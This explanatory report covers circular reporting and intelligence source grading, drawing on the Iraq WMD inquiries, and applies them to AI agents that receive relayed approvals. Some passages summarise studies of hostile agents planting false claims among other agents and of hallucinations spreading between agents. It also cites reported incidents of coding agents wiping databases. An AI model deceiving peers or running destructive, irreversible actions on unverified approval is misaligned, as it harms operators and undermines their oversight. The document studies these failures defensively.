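# Circular reporting and source grading in intelligence analysis, and their use for AI agents that receive relayed approvals

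## What circular reporting is and how it arises among AI agents

Circular reporting occurs when information from one source arrives through several channels and the recipient mistakes it for independent reports from several sources. Four reports that an intelligence analyst receives about an event may come from four witnesses, or from one witness and three people who heard the story from him. The reports can look the same in either case, but they corroborate one another only if they come from four witnesses.

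Intelligence services guard against circular reporting mainly by grading a report's source separately from its information and by tracing reports back to their origin. The problem now also arises among AI agents, which work in teams and pass one another instructions, summaries and claims, including claims that someone with the authority to approve an action has done so. An agent may learn of the same approval from another agent, a file and a tool, even though all three reports come from a single message.

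### Sources, channels and origins

In intelligence work, a source is a person, document or device that supplies information. A report is a written or spoken account based on that information. A channel is the route a report takes to its reader, such as an embassy cable, a partner country's intelligence service or a newspaper. The origin is the person, document or observation from which the information in a chain of reports first came. A relay is a person, agent, file or tool that passes on a claim it did not establish.

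Suppose a dock worker sees a ship unloading crates at night and mentions it to a cousin. The cousin tells a diplomat over dinner, and the diplomat cables home. The analyst who opens the cable has a report from a diplomat, which may not mention the dock worker who saw the ship. Reports also change on the way. *FM 2-22.3* (2006), the US Army's field manual on collecting intelligence from people, describes further review, editing and analysis after the collector has written and edited a report. Each of these steps can improve the text, but it can also remove the wording by which a reader would have recognised the report as a version of something already on file.

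Sources are independent if they obtained their information without drawing on each other or on a shared origin. Two people who each saw a traffic accident are independent, unless they agree on a story before they talk to the police. If only one saw it and told the other, they are not independent. Instruments can lack independence too, as when two sensors give the same wrong reading because they share a faulty power supply. Independence depends on how the sources obtained the particular claim, not on how separate they are in other respects. Two rival newspapers with no owner, editor or reporter in common are still one source for a story that both took from the same news agency.

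Corroboration is support for a claim from a source independent of those already counted, and much of the ordinary protection against error depends on it. *ATP 2-33.4* (2020), the US Army's manual on intelligence analysis, has analysts judge a report's accuracy by looking for other information that supports or contradicts it. To limit the effect of falsified documents, *FM 2-22.3* relies on the normal policy of not trusting a single source. Circular reporting defeats such rules without anyone breaking them, because the analyst looks for a second source and finds what appears to be one.

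### The two basic shapes

In the simplest form of circular reporting, one source feeds several channels that all reach the same reader. This happens easily in peacekeeping operations, where military police, civil affairs officers and intelligence collectors may all call on the same mayor. If nobody coordinates the visits, headquarters receives three reports from three units about what one man said. The reports will probably differ, because the mayor stressed different things on different days and each unit writes in its own style. Those differences make the reports look more independent than they are. The American claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger somewhat fits this pattern. Two CIA reports less than four months apart both rested on information from one foreign service, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to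 Obtain Uranium*.

Circular reporting is harder to catch farther from the original source. *ATP 2-33.4* notes that higher headquarters have more reports with which to confirm or refute a claim, while the unit closest to a source can usually judge that source best. Headquarters staff are therefore best placed to notice that reports agree, but often can't easily tell whether they agree because they share a source.

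Circular reporting can also form a loop, in which a report returns to the service that issued it. Suppose service A shares a report with service B, which includes the content in its own summary without naming A. Service C repeats the content from B's summary, and A mistakes C's version for independent confirmation from abroad. A then becomes more confident in its original report, even though it has received no new evidence.

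The author Alex Haley ran into such a loop while researching *Roots* (1976), his book about his family's history. He told a group of Gambian experts his family's story about an ancestor, Kunta Kinte, and they looked for an oral historian who could confirm it. They found Kebba Fofana, whose account was strikingly similar to Haley's. It later emerged that Fofana was in effect retelling what Haley had told the experts. Online reference works are also prone to circular reporting. In 2009 somebody entered the wrong release year, 1991, in Wikipedia's article on a Casio watch, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. Because the BBC is usually reliable, the error was then hard to remove, even though primary sources repeatedly gave 1989.

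Language models can produce circular reporting on their own when text that a model generated comes back to a model as input. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) compared outputs with and without this recirculation. Complete false claims were more common with recirculation, but the models endorsed them outright less often and repeated some of them in cautious or attributed language. That caution helps only as long as every later relay keeps it, because a summary that drops "reportedly" turns a hedged claim into a flat statement.

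### Honest relays and planted reports

Circular reporting can arise without anyone lying. An honest intermediary may pass on a claim it believes but leave out the source, perhaps to protect an informant or to keep the summary short. It can also be deliberate, when someone wants a claim believed and chooses the channels for that purpose.

In one example from a declassified CIA paper on Soviet propaganda and forgery, Mikhail Rogov, counsellor at the Soviet embassy in Paris, told a Western diplomat on 4 April 1958 that Moscow was worried about growing political and military cooperation between France and Israel. The diplomat promptly reported this to his foreign ministry. The paper also describes false intelligence reports of the same type that surfaced in Lebanon and Italy at about the same time in 1957. An analyst who received both could easily have taken the Italian report as support for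 the Lebanese one.

Rogov only had to start the claim. The diplomat in Paris passed it on in good faith under his own government's letterhead, so the honesty of the last relay is weak evidence about a claim's origin. Someone who plants a claim can also prepare for an analyst's attempt to check it. The *Counterintelligence Glossary* (2014), a collection of definitions for US counterintelligence staff, defines a "backstop" as an arrangement that makes inquiries about a cover story produce answers that support it, so an analyst who telephones to verify the story will hear it confirmed.

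Planting is unusual. *FM 2-22.3* treats captured documents as generally truthful, since the enemy wrote them for his own use, and calls deliberate falsification an exception. But the glossary quotes a 2005 official inquiry which found that double-agent operations by Cuba, East Germany, the Soviet Union and others had completely fooled American intelligence several times.

Among AI agents, circular reporting can begin without any intent to deceive, when a language model hallucinates, or generates a false statement as if it were fact. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how the false claim spreads. It enters the text that neighbouring agents work from, they treat it as supporting evidence, and it seems more credible as more of them repeat it. The reports all trace back to the hallucination, with no observation behind them.

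*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) measured the planted version using records from Terrarium, an environment in which agents coordinate through shared message boards. The task was to schedule a meeting, and hostile agents falsely claimed that one participant would be travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked the same agents about the travel again, each time removing different messages chosen by a scoring method.

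| Conversation shown to the agent | False answers |
|---|---|
| Complete | 58% |
| Without the single message scored as most necessary | 50% |
| Without a random selection, as many as the method removed | 41% |
| Without the messages the method selected | 2% |

Removing the selected messages raised correct answers from 18% to 80%. Removing only the most important message had little effect, because other messages still supported the false belief. Correcting one copy of a claim may therefore leave the belief almost intact. The 58% figure does not measure how often agents are deceived this way, because an agent had already been deceived in all 220 cases.

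A claim can keep circulating after the person or agent who planted it has left. In the experiments in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents each held a piece of the evidence and had to recover a fact by talking to one another. They could do this when all of them were honest, but one deceiver who held a key piece did substantial damage, and honest agents could go on relaying the false evidence after the deceiver had left.

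### A chain of AI agents

In this report, an AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running a command, sending a message or changing a file. Several agents usually share a large job.

The operator is the company or person that deploys the agents and sets their standing instructions. The user is the person who gives the agents a task, and may be an employee or customer of the operator. An orchestrating agent receives the task and divides it among subagents, which return their results. A tool is a program that an agent can call, for instance to query a database or open a ticket (an entry in a work-tracking system). A shared file is a document that several agents read and write, such as a plan or a log.

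An agent passes work or information to the next agent in the chain through a message or summary called a handoff. A subagent often cannot see the conversation in which the operator or user explained what they wanted. It has the handoff and whatever it can find in tickets and files, so most of what it knows about people's wishes is relayed.

A principal is a person or organisation entitled to instruct an AI agent or approve its actions. The operator is a principal, and so is the user, within the limits the operator sets. A ticket or log is not a principal, though it may contain a principal's words. A relayed approval is a message from an intermediary saying that a principal approved an action. An operator who writes "delete the old records" to an agent gives first-hand approval. If an orchestrating agent instead tells a subagent "the operator has approved deleting the old records", the subagent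 has a relayed approval. Teams of agents could hardly work without relayed approvals, because no operator can speak to every subagent about every step.

Circular reporting can easily arise in such chains. Several agents may read one shared file and each report its content as a finding. An agent may also write a line in a log and later read it back. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested groups of agents that drew on a shared feed, and more than half still accepted a rumour, whether the group decided by majority vote or submitted the matter to a judge with access to the original material. The paper also points out that summarising tends to hide a common source but keep the agreement visible, so a connection that one agent only inferred can later be reported as verified.

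The problem has also appeared outside planned experiments on rumours. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) examines incidents from 2026, documented by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, in which autonomous agents built plans and conventions around a false claim about how a program would score their work. Agents had read the claim in a document, one asserted it, and another agreed. The agents signed their messages, so they could check who had made a statement, but not whether the signer had tested it or only read it somewhere. A peer that has seen something for itself can supply real evidence, but it is difficult for the recipient to tell that peer from one that is repeating what it read.

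### The database example

Suppose a company has moved its customer records to a new system and given an agent the job of deleting the old database, which is still running. The command takes moments, and the company may not be able to undo it. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the coding agent Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* concerns a similar allegation against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person who notices a mistake halfway through such a deletion has little time to stop it.

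Before it runs the command, the agent looks for approval and finds four statements that the operator has given it.

| Where the agent finds the statement | What it contains | Where the statement came from |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff from the planning agent | "The operator approved deletion" | A message in a shared channel |
| Ticket | "Approved by: operator" | The planning agent, which opened the ticket |
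| Reply from a second subagent | "Yes, the operator signed off" | The ticket |
| Log entry | "Operator approval confirmed" | The second subagent's reply |

The deleting agent has the first two columns but not the third. All four statements derive from one message in the shared channel, in which someone wrote that the operator was happy for the old customer database to go. Nobody verified who wrote it. The log contains the word "confirmed", although no one had confirmed anything with the operator. If the planning agent now checks the log before releasing the final step, it will find apparent confirmation of its own handoff. The example will then contain a loop as well as a single origin with several channels.

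The operator may have written the message after checking the backups, or may have meant a test copy with a similar name. An employee with no authority over customer data may have written it. An agent may have produced it by misreading an earlier discussion, or an intruder may have put it there. In each case, the deleting agent could find the same four statements in the same words. Refusing the deletion also has drawbacks. The old database costs money to run and holds personal data that the company may have a duty to erase, and a company would soon stop using an agent that rejected every relayed approval.

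Before it acts, the agent therefore has to decide how much four statements from one origin should raise its confidence that the operator approved, and whether any amount of confidence in a relayed approval can replace the approval itself.

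## How one source came to look like several before the Iraq war

Before the 2003 Iraq war, American and British analysts had to weigh several reports of the same thing without being able to see where the reports came from. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment for the government, on Iraq's weapons. They stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because they believed it could make them in mobile factories. They also included a report that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger. After the invasion, investigators found no biological weapons or mobile factories.

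Official inquiries then traced both claims back through the files. The fullest American account is the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), written by a panel that the president had asked to explain the error. The Senate Intelligence Committee and a British review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, had both published reports in July 2004.

The biological weapons claim rested mainly on one man who fabricated information, and the analysts who used his reports knew they came from one man. The uranium claim comes closer to circular reporting, because one set of forged papers reached Washington by two routes. Popular accounts tend to merge the two into one story about a single source repeated among intelligence services.

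### Curveball's path to Washington

Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi chemical engineer, left Iraq in 1999 and sought asylum in Germany. He told the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile units to evade UN inspectors. The Americans gave him the code name Curveball. The BND questioned him and shared the results with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. In *CURVEBALL Background*, the DIA's director at the time told his superiors that the agency sent questions to its foreign partner and published the reports that came back (Jacoby, 2005). It issued 95 of them between January 2000 and September 2001.

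| Step | What happened | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Debriefing | Curveball described the mobile factories to the BND | The BND did not let American services question him about his story |
| Relay | The DIA's human intelligence branch sent out 95 reports | The branch made no attempt to validate him |
| Analysis | CIA analysts found the reports detailed and plausible | The analysts explained away satellite images that contradicted him |
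| Estimate, October 2002 | The agencies attributed the claim to multiple sources | The drafters did not explain that nearly all of it came from one man |
| UN speech, February 2003 | Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the Security Council | Doubts inside the CIA never reached Powell |

The most serious failure came at the second step. Officials in the DIA's human intelligence branch told the WMD Commission that they were only a conduit, and that a source was validated if analysts believed the information. But an analyst reading a report can judge only whether the story is consistent, technically possible and in keeping with the access the source claims. Somebody who handles sources has to find out whether the source had that access and what he wanted in return. Analysts believed Curveball's reports, but nobody had checked his access or his motives.

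The analysts also had evidence against Curveball. Satellite images showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly used at a site near Baghdad. Most analysts decided the wall was temporary, and some speculated that Iraq had put it up to deceive American satellites. But the wall was solid, six feet high and had stood since 1997, and Curveball did not know it existed.

Meanwhile the wording grew firmer. In December 2000 a CIA paper attributed the claim to a single source and cautioned that the agency could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents, and in September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had the mobile units. The Estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed credible. "Credible" apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible,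 but an ordinary reader would have taken it to mean that he was reliable. Intelligence grading scales record these two judgments separately.

The volume of reports made matters worse for readers outside the agencies. The WMD Commission observed that when the president's intelligence briefing covers one topic day after day, the items seem to confirm each other, even if they all come from the same source. Some insiders were misled too. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny this if anyone asked. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that other reporting supported the claim and could not imagine that Curveball was the only source.

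After the war, CIA analysts learned from Curveball's former supervisors that he had lost his job in 1995, the year the secret programme had supposedly begun. Travel records showed he had been abroad in 1998 when, by his account, an accident at a production site killed 12 workers. The CIA questioned him in March 2004 and then withdrew his reports. It suspected he had wanted asylum. In 2011 he admitted inventing the story and said he had done it to bring down the Iraqi government.

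It is less clear how much Curveball himself exaggerated. *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that five senior officials of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, said they had warned the Americans that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. That is hard to reconcile with the American record, in which he claimed to have been present at a production run. The Germans had an interest in shifting the blame, but nobody in Washington could check the reports against his own words. The BND refused to give the CIA the original transcripts, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. When Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) questioned him after the war, it found that the reports it had received through its foreign partner lacked significant detail. By his fuller account, the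 trailers would have made a wet slurry that did not keep well, so they were poorly suited to building a stockpile.

### The sources said to confirm him

The agencies believed that three other people supported Curveball's account. Each had supplied a single report on mobile facilities.

The second source was another asylum seeker, who told the DIA in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for biological weapons. When satellites did not find the equipment at the site he named, analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding it. In October 2003 he contradicted his earlier statement. The DIA did not withdraw the 2001 report or explain the change to the CIA.

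The third was an Iraqi major whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, had brought to the DIA. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator, and in May 2002 the DIA issued a notice saying so. But it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts who found the report in their databases had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from the same man.

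By July 2002 his story was back in finished intelligence. The WMD Commission found from the Estimate's source notes that the Estimate took the story from *Vanity Fair*, which had quoted him that May as an unnamed defector. Powell then told the Security Council that an Iraqi major who had defected "confirmed" the mobile laboratories. A DIA official who knew about the fabrication notice had attended both meetings held to check the speech, but did not realise that the passage came from the same man.

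The major's claim had reached the agencies through an official channel and through a magazine, and the magazine version carried no warning. This resembles circular reporting, but the available evidence does not suggest that the Estimate's drafters counted him twice. The magazine brought a discredited source back under a description that hid who he was.

The fourth source reported fermentation units mounted on trucks and railway cars. This report had considerable influence inside the CIA. At a heated meeting on 19 December 2002, an operations officer, one of the staff who handle sources, argued that Curveball's information should not be relied on. A weapons analyst replied that it was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by another source, meaning the fourth. The CIA later discovered that the fourth source had relayed his information from someone else.

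Britain received similar support in September 2002, when an established SIS source quoted a new sub-source (a person who gives information to a source). The sub-source described mobile fermentation systems supposedly intended to make protein for food or animal feed. He had suspicions about their purpose but did not connect the systems with biological warfare. The British government stated in its dossier that month that recent intelligence "confirms" that Iraq's military had mobile facilities. The British and American descriptions are similar, and the published inquiries conceal both informants' identities, so an outsider cannot tell whether London and Washington were relying on the same person.

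As far as anyone has shown, Curveball and the other sources did not copy one another, but none of them provided sound support for the claim. The CIA looked for a link between Curveball and the Iraqi National Congress and found none. Independent sources can still be wrong in the same direction if they have similar reasons to mislead, and exiles and asylum seekers could both gain by telling Western services about Iraqi weapons. The idea was also available before any of them spoke, because UN inspectors had reported in January 1999 that Iraq once considered mobile production.

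The operations officer pointed out that the technical corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to certain places, and asked whether he could have learned other details from published material. If he had, that material could not independently confirm his story.

A clearer case of circular reporting came after the invasion. In spring 2003 coalition forces found two trailers. When Curveball was shown photographs of them, he identified components like those he had described. In May the CIA cited the trailers as evidence of a hidden biological programme. Curveball's earlier claims had led people to see the trailers as weapons factories, and he then vouched for the discovery. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly produced hydrogen.

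Curveball's reports also influenced the agencies' judgment about Iraq's chemical weapons. One CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of the agencies' confidence in that judgment rested on their confidence about Iraq's biological weapons. Some chemical weapons analysts had doubted that Iraq held large stocks, and the reports of mobile factories helped persuade them. A reader who saw the two conclusions side by side might well have thought that each supported the other.

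### The forged Niger papers

The uranium claim began with forged papers that described a sale by Niger to Iraq. The WMD Commission could not establish who had forged them or why. The CIA received reports of their contents from a foreign intelligence service months before it received the papers themselves.

| Date | What happened | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 to March 2002 | A foreign service gave the CIA three reports, one with the supposed text of a deal for 500 tons of uranium | The CIA did not establish what lay behind the text |
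| October 2002 | The agencies included the reported deal in the Estimate | The drafters overstated what the agencies knew |
| 9 October 2002 | An Italian journalist gave the papers to the US embassy in Rome | CIA officers who received them did not examine them or send them to the agency's analysts |
| January 2003 | CIA analysts again cited Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa as evidence of a nuclear programme | The analysts left out the State Department's doubts about the papers |
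| March 2003 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) identified the papers as forgeries | None: this was the first effective check |

The forgery was poor. The IAEA, the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes, found faulty letterheads, false signatures and wrong official titles. One paper cited an outdated law, and one passage dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that day was a Friday.

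Some of these mistakes also appeared in the foreign service's report of February 2002, which contained the supposed text of the agreement. Two people who had separately seen a genuine contract would be unlikely to make the same mistakes about it. The CIA concluded that the original reports were based on the forgeries. The same forgeries had therefore reached the American government twice, first as intelligence from a friendly service and then as documents from a journalist. This is circular reporting in the proper sense. The papers resembled the earlier reports because both had the same origin, although the resemblance could easily have been taken for confirmation.

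In the *Niger Conclusions* of its 2004 report, the Senate committee judged that analysts could reasonably suspect Iraq of seeking uranium until the papers arrived in October 2002. That judgment is somewhat generous, because some of the telltale errors had been in the CIA's files since February. According to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, the committee also faulted the CIA for not obtaining and examining the papers until long after they became available, even though State Department analysts already thought they were probably inauthentic.

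The CIA had made one attempt to check the story on the ground, sending Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no uranium contract with Iraq and would have known if one existed. He also recalled that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999. He took this as a hint about uranium and did not pursue it. His account was some evidence that Iraq was interested in uranium, but it counted against a sale.

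After the forgery was exposed, the DIA told the Office of the Secretary of Defense that other information still corroborated the claim. That information was the report on Wilson's trip and a report that uranium bound for Iraq was in a warehouse in Benin. A Defense Department officer had already looked inside the warehouse and seen what appeared to be bales of cotton, but his branch took about two months to report it.

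The CIA withdrew the foreign service's three reports in April 2003. Its officials later said they had reissued one of them with a warning because it contained information that was not in the forged documents. In June 2003, CIA analysts told Tenet that they no longer had enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad.

The forgery had meanwhile made the agencies seem to agree more. Energy Department analysts rejected the main evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, a purchase of aluminium tubes, because they thought the tubes were unsuited to enriching uranium. They still accepted that Iraq had revived the programme, partly because of the reports about Niger.

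### Whether Britain had separate evidence

In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President Bush attributed the uranium claim to the British government, which had published it the previous September. Before publishing it, the British had consulted the CIA, which advised against suggesting that Iraq had obtained uranium but agreed there was evidence it had sought some. The CIA's own evidence then came mainly from the three reports that rested on the forgery. If the British had relied on the CIA's agreement, the president would have been citing an ally for a claim the CIA had helped support.

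The British government claimed only that Iraq had sought uranium, not that it had bought any, and said it had grounds for this other than the forged papers. Lord Butler's review found that intelligence from several sources indicated that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium. Uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports, so that purpose was plausible. Separate intelligence concerned inquiries in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The review also found that the government did not have the forged papers when it made its judgment. It concluded that the British statement and Bush's were both well-founded, and that the forgery did not undermine them.

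Two members of Parliament, Jones and Smith (2004), expressed "grave doubts" about the claim's truth in their submission to the review, *The 'uranium from Africa' claim*. Jones was not satisfied with the finding and later published a response. The IAEA had told the review that it had seen no evidence of an attempted purchase apart from the forged papers, though it could not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium. It had also interviewed the Iraqi ambassador who made the 1999 visit, and he said he had gone to deliver an invitation to Niger's president.

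London's lack of the papers is weaker evidence of independence from the forgery than the review implied. The CIA received what purported to be the full text of the agreement about eight months before the papers arrived. A British source could likewise have passed on information from the same forgery without anyone in London realising. The British case depends on where its several sources got their information, and the published review does not identify those sources, so nobody outside government can tell from the public evidence whether the British reports were independent.

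### British reports from people SIS had not met

The British review found another weakness in SIS's reporting on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Two sources had supplied about two-thirds of the reports that SIS circulated on these subjects in 2002. The first reported accurately on some matters, but on weapons production and stocks he could only relay what he heard from well-placed contacts in Baghdad. SIS considered the second source established and reliable, and his information on other subjects had proved correct, but his reports on chemical and biological weapons came from a new sub-source with links to opposition groups. SIS warned of those links when it issued the reports. After the war it developed serious doubts about the sub-source, and the review concluded that the reports were open to serious doubt.

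A chain of relays was enough to cause these failures, even without circular reporting. A source's good record shows that he faithfully passes on what he knows or hears, but it is much weaker evidence that a stranger he quotes is reliable. The same weakness affected the best-known claim in the British dossier, that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. After the war, SIS came to doubt one link in the chain that had relayed it.

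Secrecy removed another check in September 2002. SIS issued a report from a "new source on trial" about the production of chemical and biological agents, and showed it only to a few senior officials. Brian Jones, who led the defence ministry's technical analysts on such weapons, had objected that the draft dossier was too certain about chemical weapons production. His managers told him that a report he could not see justified the wording. SIS withdrew the report in July 2003. When it interviewed the supposed sub-source after the war, he denied ever providing the information.

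Two witnesses told the review that SIS had weakened its quality control in the 1990s by placing the officers who checked reports in the same teams as those who produced them. The head of SIS replied that the change was meant to make those teams answer for accuracy as well as output, but he accepted that SIS had too few experienced staff to scrutinise one of the Iraq cases. After the war, SIS still considered two other main sources reliable, and their reports had tended to give a less worrying picture of Iraq's weapons.

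## Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services give an incoming report two grades, because a source's general reliability does not determine whether a particular report is true. The grade for source reliability reflects how far readers can trust the source in general, given its record, access and competence. The grade for information credibility reflects how likely this particular report is to be true, given its content and any independent evidence. The 2002 Estimate on Iraq combined the two judgments when it described Curveball as credible.

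The best-known system grades the source with a letter and the information with a number, giving a grade such as B2. The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed it during the Second World War, and people still call it the Admiralty Code or the NATO System. Ewen Montagu, an officer in the division, credited the idea to its director, John Godfrey, according to Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability*. The Admiralty wanted to compare reports of the same thing that arrived weeks or months apart, according to SANS, a company that trains security staff. An officer comparing them could not always ask the colleague who received the earlier report how much he had believed it.

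### The two scales

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) gives the labels that the US Army and NATO used at the time.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
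| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

In 2003 NATO defined the grades more precisely in STANAG 2511, one of the agreements that set common procedures for its members. A source gets an A if it is "tried and trusted" and the service can depend on it with confidence. It gets an E if the service has used it before and found it unworthy of any confidence. The source grade therefore depends on the source's earlier reports.

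The information grade depends on how well a new report fits what the service already knows about the target, such as a person, a military unit or a weapons programme. A report gets a 3 if it fits the target's known behaviour but lacks confirmation. It gets a 4 if it tends to conflict with that behaviour, and a 5 if it positively contradicts earlier information or departs markedly from the established pattern. The scale therefore favours reports of familiar behaviour over reports of change. If an army that has always spent the winter in barracks starts to march in January, the first true report of the march will conflict with earlier reports and may get a 5.

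Officers must grade the source and the information independently. A source's good record must not improve the number given to the information, and one unlikely report must not lower the source's letter grade.

### Three reports from one port

Suppose a service wants to know whether a freighter is delivering artillery shells to a port. Three reports reach the officer who grades them.

A smuggler says that a freighter unloaded shells at the east pier on Monday night. He has sold the service four stories before, all of them false, so the officer grades his reliability E. The officer then sets that record aside and checks the information against other evidence. A drone photograph from Tuesday morning shows crates of shells on the pier, and a customs guard who has never met the smuggler told another officer that he had opened one. The photograph and the guard independently confirm the report,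 so the information gets a 1. The combined grade, E1, means that the source is unreliable but other sources have confirmed the information.

A harbour clerk then says that the freighter sailed on Wednesday. The officer grades him A because he has supplied accurate information for six years. Nobody else has reported the departure, but the freighter left on a Wednesday after each of its earlier visits, so the officer grades the information 2. On Friday a new photograph shows the freighter still at the pier. The clerk had copied the departure from a timetable, and the captain had changed his plans. The officer lowers the information grade to 5 but leaves the clerk at A, because one honest mistake in six years barely affects his record. The grade is now A5, for a false report from a good source. The original A2 was reasonable given what the officer knew on Wednesday.

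The last report is an unsigned letter saying that the shells are for a militia nobody at the service has heard of. The officer grades it F6 because he cannot look up the record of an unknown writer and has no earlier reports about the militia to compare with the claim.

If the officer had given each report a single grade, the smuggler's true report and the clerk's false one might both have ended up near the middle of the scale. Separate grades show the reader that the smuggler's information is sound this time but that his next story will need checking. The reader can also reject the clerk's report and keep using him as a source.

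### Why F and 6 are not the lowest grades

The worst grades are E, which means that the source has a bad record, and 5, which means that there is evidence against the report. F and 6 come after them in the table but mean that the officer lacks the information to judge. The officer gives an F when there is no record of the source to go on, as with the unsigned letter, and a 6 when there is nothing to compare the report with.

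The difference affects what the service should do next. If it can identify the letter writer and check a few of his claims, his F may become a B within weeks. An E source has already failed similar checks.

People who use the code tend to overlook this distinction. Samet asked Army officers which information grade they would expect to find beside each source grade, and most of them thought the two were related. On average, the officers in this group expected information from an F source to be graded "improbable" 21% of the time and "confirmed" only 9% of the time. They were treating a source they knew nothing about much like a bad one. Samet also complained that F and 6 let analysts avoid a difficult evaluation.

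### What earns a 1

Under STANAG 2511, the officer can rate a report 1 only if he is certain that it comes from a different source than the information already on file. If he cannot guarantee that the sources are independent, he can rate it 2 at most, and only if earlier reports make the claim likely. In the American matrix in *FM 2-22.3*, which Wikipedia reproduces, a 1 means that other independent sources have confirmed the information.

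Matching reports are therefore not enough for a grade of 1. Suppose there had been no drone photograph, and the customs guard had only repeated what the smuggler told him in a bar. The officer would have had two matching reports but no corroboration. If he did not know about the conversation, he would probably still have written a 1, and later readers would have taken the delivery as confirmed. An accurate grade depends on the officer knowing where both reports came from, so services try to trace reports back to their origins.

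The wording of STANAG 2511 can also lead to mistakes, because "another source" can mean another person or another origin. In the Niger case, the Italian journalist and the foreign service were different sources in the ordinary sense, but both had drawn on the same forged papers. Samet raised a similar problem when he asked what an officer should do if a few sources confirm one another's reports of something highly improbable. Such a report, rated 1, does not obviously deserve more belief than an ordinary report rated 2.

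NATO has since changed the label. In its 2016 scale, which Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) used in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, the top grade is "completely credible". A reader who sees only that label can no longer tell that the grade relates to a second source.

### The British police scale

The British police use a code called 3x5x2, which has three grades for the source, five for the information and two for handling. The College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* defines the source grades as "reliable" (1), "untested" (2) and "not reliable" (3). A reliable source must be competent and have given truthful information in the past. "Untested" is the middle grade, so readers of the police scale have less reason to mistake an unknown source for a bad one.

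The information grades differ more from the Admiralty Code, because most of them record how the source came to know something.

| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The source knows it directly | An officer on patrol saw a man hide a package |
| B | The source knows it indirectly, and there is corroboration | A shopkeeper heard about the package from a customer, and a camera recorded the man hiding it |
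| C | The source knows it indirectly | A shopkeeper heard about the package from a customer |
| D | There is no means of assessing it | An anonymous caller mentioned the package |
| E | There is reason to believe it is false | The man was in prison on the day in question |

In the police code, grade C covers anything a source has only heard from someone else. The British reports on Iraq that SIS's established source relayed from a new sub-source would have carried a C however good his own record was, and that would have been useful to their readers. The scale works much less well when a source lies about how he knows something. Curveball claimed to have been present at a production run, and an officer who believed him would have graded that an A. Police staff are supposed to question a source about how he knows something, but an inventive source can make up the answers.

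The rule for a B is stricter than the Admiralty Code's rule for a 1. Corroboration has to come from separate intelligence graded A, which means its source knew the matter at first hand, and staff have to make sure that it does not go back to the same original source. Ten reports from people who only heard a rumour therefore stay at C unless first-hand intelligence corroborates them.

The police also use the grade to convey information that they leave out of the text. To protect informants, staff must not reveal in the body of a report whether the source was a person or a device, or how close the source was to the events. A later reader may therefore have only the letter in the grade to show whether the source saw something or heard about it.

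The police code and the Admiralty Code are easy to confuse. The letter describes the information in the police code and the source in the Admiralty Code. "A1" is the best possible grade in the Admiralty Code. In the police system, it is a handling condition that lets the recipient combine the intelligence with other material but not act on it directly.

British police previously used a 5x5x5 code, with five source grades and five handling codes. According to Pangea Research's *The 5x5x5 system*, they shortened it so that patrol officers and others working under time pressure could grade faster and more consistently.

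### Whether officers keep the grades apart

Researchers have tested the Admiralty Code since the 1960s, mostly on military officers. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) examined the grades on reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had any grades, as Samet recounts. Of the graded reports, 87% carried one of the six matching pairs (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and 74% were graded B2.

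In a follow-up, Baker and Mace had officers on an intelligence course grade reports and compared their grades with the school's. The officers differed from the school on the source about 15% of the time and on the information about 49% of the time. A flow diagram that led them through a series of simple questions made no difference.

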